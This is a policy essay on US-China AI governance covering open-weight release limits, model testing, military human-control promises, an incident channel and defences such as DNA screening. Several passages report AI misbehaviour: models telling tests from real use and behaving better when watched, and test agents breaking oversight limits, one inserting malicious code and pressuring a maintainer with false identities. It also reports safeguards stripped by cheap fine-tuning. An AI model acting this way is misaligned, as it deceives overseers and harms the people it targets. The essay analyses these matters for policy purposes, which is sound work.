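Washington could make a smaller concession by offering access to the American market. It could lift the order that removed DeepSeek's products from federal civilian agencies, at least for models that agencies run on their own machines. It could also abandon the sanctions over distillation that the Trump administration considered imposing on Chinese laboratories in July, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Better still, it could promise not to restrict any Chinese open model that had passed the joint tests, so that Chinese developers would benefit directly from taking part.

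Hedlin suggests that the United States share new methods for making open models safer, much as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union and later Russia. Washington would lose little by doing so, but the methods would be worth less to Beijing than chips, because Chinese companies don't lose customers when their models are easy to modify.

The United States could also share software flaws with China through Gold Eagle, a clearing house the White House announced in July. Gold Eagle collects flaws found with AI and passes them to American defenders, and it could tell China about those in software that both countries use. Chinese defenders would then regain some of the protection they lost when their own companies stopped publishing the strongest models. American intelligence agencies might object, because they sometimes want to keep such flaws for themselves.

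Finally, Washington could accept tests of American closed models, as Amodei's proposal would require. Beijing would find it much easier to accept a threshold that could also delay an American launch than one that applied only to published weights.

### Would a limit concentrate power and weaken defence?

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open weights may make the world less safe. Most countries cannot train a frontier model, and he cites a finding that only 39 countries have public cloud regions, 30 of which offer AI chips. Countries that cannot train their own models would depend on a few foreign companies if they could not download models. He expects many users would instead turn to informal channels and unsupervised providers, where nobody could see what they were doing.

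His evidence for this shift is indirect. It includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. People clearly evade restrictions on chips and chatbots, but a rule that blocked only the most dangerous new models would leave almost all other models available, so users would have much less reason to evade it. His argument is stronger against a general ban, or against a threshold so low that it blocked ordinary programming models.

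Gomes also points out that attackers can fine-tune some closed models. In one experiment, researchers removed a closed OpenAI model's safeguards with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. But OpenAI could fix that vulnerability or suspend the account. Gomes would rather let weights circulate and have chips report what they are running. That would require new hardware in most of the world's computers, and he admits older chips are a problem.

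Commey objects that withholding a model can hurt defence, because it delays only people who have no other way to get the model's capability. Well-funded attackers might steal the model, distil it or use a foreign substitute, while a small hospital waits. Under Commey's illustrative rates, 61 percent of skilled attackers and 50 percent of defenders would have a substitute after a year of restriction. Publishing the model at the start would therefore help defenders more than skilled attackers, but it would help casual attackers most, because they have almost no other way to get such a model.

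Which effect is larger depends on numbers that nobody knows. Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards did best in 44 percent of them, giving defenders early access in 31 percent, keeping the model closed in 18 percent, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7 percent. He warns against reading these percentages as probabilities. With a wider range of assumptions, keeping the model closed did best almost as often as publishing it with safeguards.

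The break-in at Hugging Face is a real example of his argument. When commercial models refused to help, investigators used the open model GLM-5.2 to work through more than 17,000 recorded events. A limit on new releases would not have taken GLM-5.2 away from them. In future, trusted defenders could receive the weights of stronger models privately, as Commey suggests for critical infrastructure, although every extra copy could leak.

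Amodei doubts that wide access favours defenders in biology. He fears that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. If defenders need three years on average and attackers keep the rate Commey uses, Commey's formula gives defenders a 26 percent chance of finishing before attackers get a substitute, even if the weights are never published. Giving defenders a short period of early access would achieve very little. The case for keeping weights private indefinitely is therefore much stronger for biology than for hacking.

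### Could safety standards become trade weapons?

Loke and Casper expect both governments to be tempted to misuse a shared standard. American officials worry about losing control of the market for open models, and the strictest rules would help American companies that sell closed ones. China has some reason to be suspicious, since American officials considered banning Chinese models soon after Kimi K3 appeared. China could also misuse a standard, for example by finding that an American model failed the test just before its launch.

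The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing on tests and thresholds before anyone knew whose model would fail. Amodei cites industry proposals to test the most capable models, whether open or closed and regardless of origin, and exempt weaker ones. He says he never aimed to protect American companies from competition, but his company, Anthropic, competes with open models, so Beijing would want evidence beyond his statement.

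The openness that Loke and Casper emphasise would help here. If CAISI regularly rated Chinese models as more dangerous than they were, Chinese researchers could repeat the tests on models already public and publish the difference. They could not do that for a model that had failed and stayed private, so the decisions most likely to cause a dispute would be the hardest to check. Letting testers from both countries examine such a model would help, but its developer would have to trust foreign officials with its most valuable file, the weights.

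### Can testers measure the danger?

Ordinary tests show only what testers managed to make a model do, so Tse and colleagues want developers to attack their own models before release, by editing the weights as well as fine-tuning. They also warn that frontier models increasingly tell tests apart from real use, so a model might behave better during testing.

A release threshold based on test scores would also mean little when models score almost the same. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight* (2026), OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge relevant to weapons. The paper notes that the British and American governments recognise restricting open releases as one of the strongest safeguards but have no clear procedure for doing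 so. An agreement would have to specify who acts on a failed test and how quickly.

Chance is the easier part to deal with. In the example above, the new model averaged one step more than the best public one. If single attempts typically vary by six steps, showing a difference that small would take about 290 attempts per model, rather than ten. At $46 per attempt, AISI's estimate for GLM-5.2, that is roughly $13,000 per model, which either government could easily afford.

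More attempts won't help if the testers have overlooked a method of attack. They can reasonably leave a margin for this by setting the limit below the level they consider dangerous, because a company whose safe model is blocked by mistake loses some months of sales, while publishing a dangerous model can't be undone. But the margin can't be very wide. If the danger began at 24 steps and testers thought their results might be eight steps too low, they would have to block every model that scored above 16, including Kimi K3, which already averages 17.

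## Do limits on use work where limits on models do not?

A commitment on how AI is used still applies however many models are public. If the Chinese army promises never to let AI order a missile launch, the promise covers a Chinese model, a downloaded American one and one not yet built. The United States and China have made two such promises about their armed forces and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. These steps could help prevent a war between the two countries, but they do much less to stop private attackers. Protecting the likely targets is more useful against such attackers.

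### The nuclear statement

Camp and Bachman call Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons the most significant result of the AI talks up to that point. Neither side gave up much by making it. American nuclear policy had included a similar rule since 2022, and few leaders want to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war. A government that gains nothing by breaking a promise will probably keep it, which matters here because neither side can check the other's compliance. Inspectors would need access to some of the most secret computers in the world, and technicians could change the software after the inspection.

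The statement covers the decision but not the information behind it, so a president who launched missiles because of a mistaken AI summary would still have kept the promise. American policy also requires human involvement in actions critical to informing the president's decision. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would attack with so few and correctly reported a false alarm. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI systems could amplify leaders' blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm them with information in a crisis.

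A less extreme version of this may already have happened. According to HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship*, an American military analyst used a chatbot to prepare an assessment that wrongly concluded a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear materials. American aircraft were reportedly in the air to intercept the ship before anyone caught the mistake. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology industry is too busy with imaginary disasters to pay attention to this real one. The HeadTopics article summarises another report, so the details are uncertain. But if the account is right, a human wrote the assessment and humans sent the aircraft, so a rule requiring human involvement would not have prevented the incident.

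A more mundane rule might have worked, one requiring armed forces to label every assessment that relied on AI and have someone check it against the original evidence before anyone acted on it. HeadTopics also reports a warning that several American agencies will probably use the same underlying models. Their assessments could then agree because they shared an error, and a commander might mistake the agreement for confirmation.

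Russia has not joined the 2024 statement. The declaration that Xi, Putin and Trump issued in Shenzhen promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but does not mention AI, according to the full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Even that dialogue may make little progress. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) includes the objection that three-way negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than those of Russia and the United States.

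### The Shenzhen understanding

Bessent described the 19 November understanding in three ways in one interview, quoted in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without a human involved.

The three versions forbid different things. Many warships have guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a human would be too slow. If such a system counts as AI, the first version forbids it, while the other two allow it unless shooting down a missile is a "major" action. The same problem arises for a swarm of small drones, or for a program that breaks into an enemy's radar network before any shooting starts. As TechRadar notes, the governments still have to decide which operations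 are major and how much human participation is enough.

The Chinese account, which leaves out military AI, doesn't settle the matter. The human control that Xi calls for in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) could apply to an army, a chatbot or a power station. No written statement from the talks includes the understanding Bessent described, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China is not known to have denied the promise, but the only public evidence for it is one American official's description.

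Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents. He said that without clear limits on which decisions stay with humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said they had spent about twenty seconds approving each target marked by a program called Lavender. The Israeli army disputed the report. An officer who spent only twenty seconds on each target would still be "involved" enough in the decision to satisfy any of Bessent's versions.

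Other countries will rarely be able to tell whether either side is keeping the promise. They can see a missile but not who approved it or whether that person really considered the decision, and an army could write the approval into its records afterwards. An earlier promise about use was easier to check. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal commercial secrets by hacking for the benefit of its companies. The security company FireEye reported the next June that break-ins by the China-based groups it followed had fallen from about sixty a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten. Most of that fall came before the agreement, so other causes must have contributed, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its word. Still, victims and security companies could see whether the hacking continued.

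Narrower promises would be easier to interpret. American and Chinese security experts proposed several in September, including putting nuclear systems off limits and requiring human control over consequential cyberattacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. An American program found inside a Chinese nuclear command network would breach the first of these however long an officer had thought about it, provided Beijing could show who had put it there.

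### What the incident channel could carry

The channel is meant for moments when one government cannot tell what the other is doing. Baptista and Chen (2026) reported in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing could have only minutes to judge whether the other government was responsible. Stanciuc writes that Bessent described the aim in September as moving "from opaque to more transparency". She also cites a Nikkei report that the American side planned to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

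Stephen Wu, an investment manager, told AFP that the channel's value would depend on whether the text defines an "incident" and on who staffs each end, The Straits Times reported. He asked whether a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash would count. Too narrow a definition would exclude unforeseen incidents, while one that covers every AI-assisted break-in would produce so many messages that officials might miss an important one.

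American agencies have already defined one type of incident for their own use. On 16 October the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance on "control incidents", according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. These are significant actions by highly capable AI agents that break the limits on their task or on human oversight without instructions from an operator or attacker. AISI saw such actions in 10 of 122 test runs in July. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the person in charge, who refused to accept it. Investigators found no resulting harm.

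If an American laboratory's agent did the same to a Chinese bank, it would at first look to Beijing very much like an American attack. The channel suits this case well because the laboratory runs the model. The laboratory could stop the agent and give its records to Washington, which could pass them to Beijing within hours. With an open-weight model, there may be no laboratory running it, and Washington may know as little about the incident as Beijing does.

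An urgent warning about a power station also ought to go to people who can reach the operators and the armed forces at any hour. In the earlier AI talks, the National Security Council and the State Department led for Washington, while Beijing seemed to treat the talks more as part of stabilising the whole relationship, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Two economic officials, Bessent and He Lifeng, set up the 2026 dialogue. Even with the right contacts, one side may refuse to talk. The Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

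### An attack on a power grid

Suppose on a January night, attackers get into the control systems of an electricity company in Ohio and cut power to two million people. Investigators trace their commands to a rented server in Indonesia. The server holds a copy of a Chinese open-weight model that somebody has fine-tuned to stop refusing requests. Whoever rented it paid in cryptocurrency under a false name.

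Washington sends a message through the channel. In the first hour, Beijing can say that it has ordered no attack and that its forces are not preparing for one. It can also say whether the Chinese grid is under attack too. Washington can't simply believe these statements, but they are useful because it can use satellites and other intelligence to partly check what the Chinese forces are doing. Each government can also explain its precautions so the other doesn't mistake them for preparations for war.

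Over the following days, Beijing can ask the model's developer when it published the weights and whether the attackers also used its paid service. The developer can help confirm which version the attackers started from, but it cannot switch off the copy in Indonesia or identify who modified it. The Indonesian police can seize the server if their government agrees, but Indonesia isn't part of the channel. By the time the police act, the attackers may have moved to another country with another copy.

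None of this shows who gave the order. Investigators can combine pieces of evidence with a standard rule of probability. They start with the odds that Beijing was responsible and multiply them by

chance of the evidence if Beijing did it ÷ chance of the evidence if someone else did it.

Suppose they initially think there is a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that Beijing was behind the attack. The chances in the table are invented, and each row starts again from 20 percent.

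| Evidence | Chance if Beijing did it | Chance if someone else did it | New probability that Beijing did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attackers used a Chinese open-weight model | 60% | 40% | 27% |
| Beijing denies responsibility | 95% | 100% | 19% |
| The attackers used a server known from earlier Chinese state operations | 30% | 3% | 71% |
| Beijing supplies records that prove accurate and helps to arrest suspects | 10% | 50% | 5% |

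The model's origin is weak evidence of who used it, because many of the best downloadable models are Chinese and criminals of any nationality might well choose one. If Chinese state hackers avoided Chinese models to hide, the chance in the first row might be 30 percent instead of 60. The probability that they were responsible would then fall to about 16 percent, so finding a Chinese model would be slight evidence against Beijing's involvement.

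Attackers can also plant evidence. In 2018 hackers disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with a program containing traces that pointed to North Korea. Researchers found that some of the traces were forged, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military officers. Casting suspicion on Beijing by using a Chinese model would be even easier, since anyone can download one.

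A denial is almost worthless as evidence because a guilty government would issue one too. Help that a guilty government would be reluctant to give is much better evidence. The two governments could therefore agree in advance on what each will supply after a serious incident, such as records from named companies within 48 hours and a police contact who can request more. According to The Straits Times, Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who supports a hotline, has pointed out that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. An agreed list of checkable steps would partly address this, but it would not settle whether a state had secretly hired criminals to carry out the attack.

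### Protection that doesn't depend on the model

Nobody in the Ohio case has broken the nuclear statement or the Shenzhen understanding, unless a government was secretly involved. Criminals and terrorists have made no such commitments, and open weights help them most, since governments can build or buy their own models. Some measures make attacks by criminals and terrorists harder whichever model they use.

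Screening DNA orders is the clearest example for biology. Someone who wants to build a dangerous virus from its published sequence needs the DNA, or a machine to make it, however good their AI model is. Many companies make DNA to order for laboratories, and those that screen compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. An industry group founded in 2009, whose members have included the Chinese company BGI, says it represents about 80 percent of the market. An attacker can look for a company in the other 20 percent, so the group's screening won't necessarily stop 80 percent of attackers.

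Screening can also be poor where it exists. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, tried to order disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 sent them. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening programs missed many of them. After a software update, the programs caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. Screening cannot catch someone who grows a natural bacterium, because that doesn't require ordering DNA.

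American and Chinese scientists have already worked together on screening DNA orders. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who signed the Beijing red lines, helped to develop SecureDNA, a free screening system, with the American biologist Kevin Esvelt and others. It keeps both the customer's order and the list of dangerous sequences secret, which matters to companies and governments that don't trust each other. The team tested it on 67 million letters of DNA from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China. The two governments have no known agreement to require screening, and the American rules of 2024 applied only to buyers with federal funding. In May 2025, Trump ordered officials to revise those rules.

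The equivalent measure against hacking is to repair software. In March 2017, Microsoft issued a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry program used that flaw to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including computers at British hospitals and Chinese universities. The fix blocked that method of spreading on computers where people had installed it. The US National Security Agency had known about the flaw and kept it for its own use until its tools leaked.

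AI can now do part of the repair work. In the final of a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in August 2025, teams' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and repaired 43 of them. Each task cost about $150 on average. But attackers can learn from a published repair where the flaw was, as the attacks on Firefox with GLM-5.3 showed, so users have to install the repair quickly. Hospitals and electricity companies often can't, because they would have to interrupt a service or replace old equipment.

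Cooperation between the two countries on software flaws has declined. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba reported a very serious flaw in Log4j, a free program used worldwide, to the American foundation that maintains it. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw. In 2025 Microsoft stopped giving some Chinese security companies sample attack code in advance because it suspected that a leak had helped hackers. Sharing through Gold Eagle, the American clearing house for flaws, would have to overcome suspicion on both sides. It could sensibly start with free software that hospitals or banks in both countries use, with everyone receiving the fix on the same day.

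Electricity companies can also limit the damage when an attack succeeds. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Crews drove to the substations and switched it back on by hand, in most places within six hours. In 2022 Ukrainian defenders found and removed a malicious program before it could cause another blackout. Keeping equipment that people can operate by hand works whichever model the attackers use, and it also helps after storms and ordinary breakdowns. It is expensive, though, and a company that has replaced its crews with remote controls would have to hire and train people again.

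The United States and China can each protect their own grids without the other's permission. They are unlikely to help each other much, because neither will want to show the other where its grid is weak. American agencies say that Chinese state hackers have broken into American power, water and transport systems to prepare for a possible conflict. China denies this and accuses the United States of similar attacks. Both countries supported a United Nations norm in 2015 against damaging another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime, but it isn't binding. KJZZ reported that growing technology outages led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director, so he has a domestic reason to take the subject seriously.

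Police can make attacks less profitable even when they can't arrest everyone responsible. In February 2024, British, American and other police seized the servers of LockBit, then the largest ransomware group, which locked victims' files and demanded payment. The man prosecutors call LockBit's leader is still in Russia, but total ransomware payments fell by about 35 percent that year, according to the research company Chainalysis. Better backups and victims' refusal to pay probably contributed.

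The United States and China cooperate against some crimes. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that joint work against drugs and online fraud had produced good results and could go further, according to Xinhua. The economist Cui Fan, quoted in Global Times, takes the drug cooperation as evidence that the two countries can handle a shared problem. Trump has repeatedly claimed that fentanyl entering the United States by sea has fallen by 97 percent, but most seized fentanyl has come over land. Online fraud resembles AI crime more closely than drug trafficking does, because it involves false identities, cryptocurrency and servers in third countries.

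Competition can affect even these cases. In October 2025, American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the head of a Cambodian business group, over huge online fraud operations. Cambodia arrested him in January 2026 and sent him to China. The United States and China had both wanted to stop the fraud, but only China got the suspect and whatever he knew. For an attack like the one on Ohio, the two governments would need to agree in advance that whichever of them obtained the suspects would share the evidence.

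### Are these first steps or a distraction?

Supporters of the channel and the military promises think both are worth having because they are possible now. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that it is remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without an official dialogue on the subject, and that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. Officials who already know each other's names and procedures will probably understand a frightening message faster than strangers would.

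Critics can answer that both governments have promised only what they wanted to do anyway. When one government keeps such a promise, the other learns little about whether it would keep one that required a sacrifice, such as holding back a popular model. KJZZ reported that Trump's November trip led more to agreements to continue discussions than to concrete changes. If leaders can announce "guardrails" that restrict no company, they may also feel less pressure to deal with the next release of dangerous weights, which cannot be undone.

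The promises address a real danger, even though the critics are right about misuse by private groups. The mistake over the Chinese ship, if it happened as described, involved an army and a chatbot, and a ban on open weights would not have prevented it. Nor would such a ban help Beijing determine whether an American agent in its power grid was an accident. The two governments need ways to handle such events whatever they decide about releases, so the useful comparison is between a vague promise about military AI and a precise one.

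The protective measures against misuse deserve more attention than the summits have given them. They could reduce harm from models already in circulation, which no release limit can do. But they are a weaker substitute for a release limit in biology than in hacking, because biological defences take longer to build and DNA screening blocks only some routes to a weapon.

A joint requirement to screen DNA orders would also test whether the governments will accept extra work for companies in both countries when neither country gains an obvious advantage in AI. Unlike the military promises, the requirement would be fairly easy to check, because each side could place test orders with the other's companies and see what arrived.
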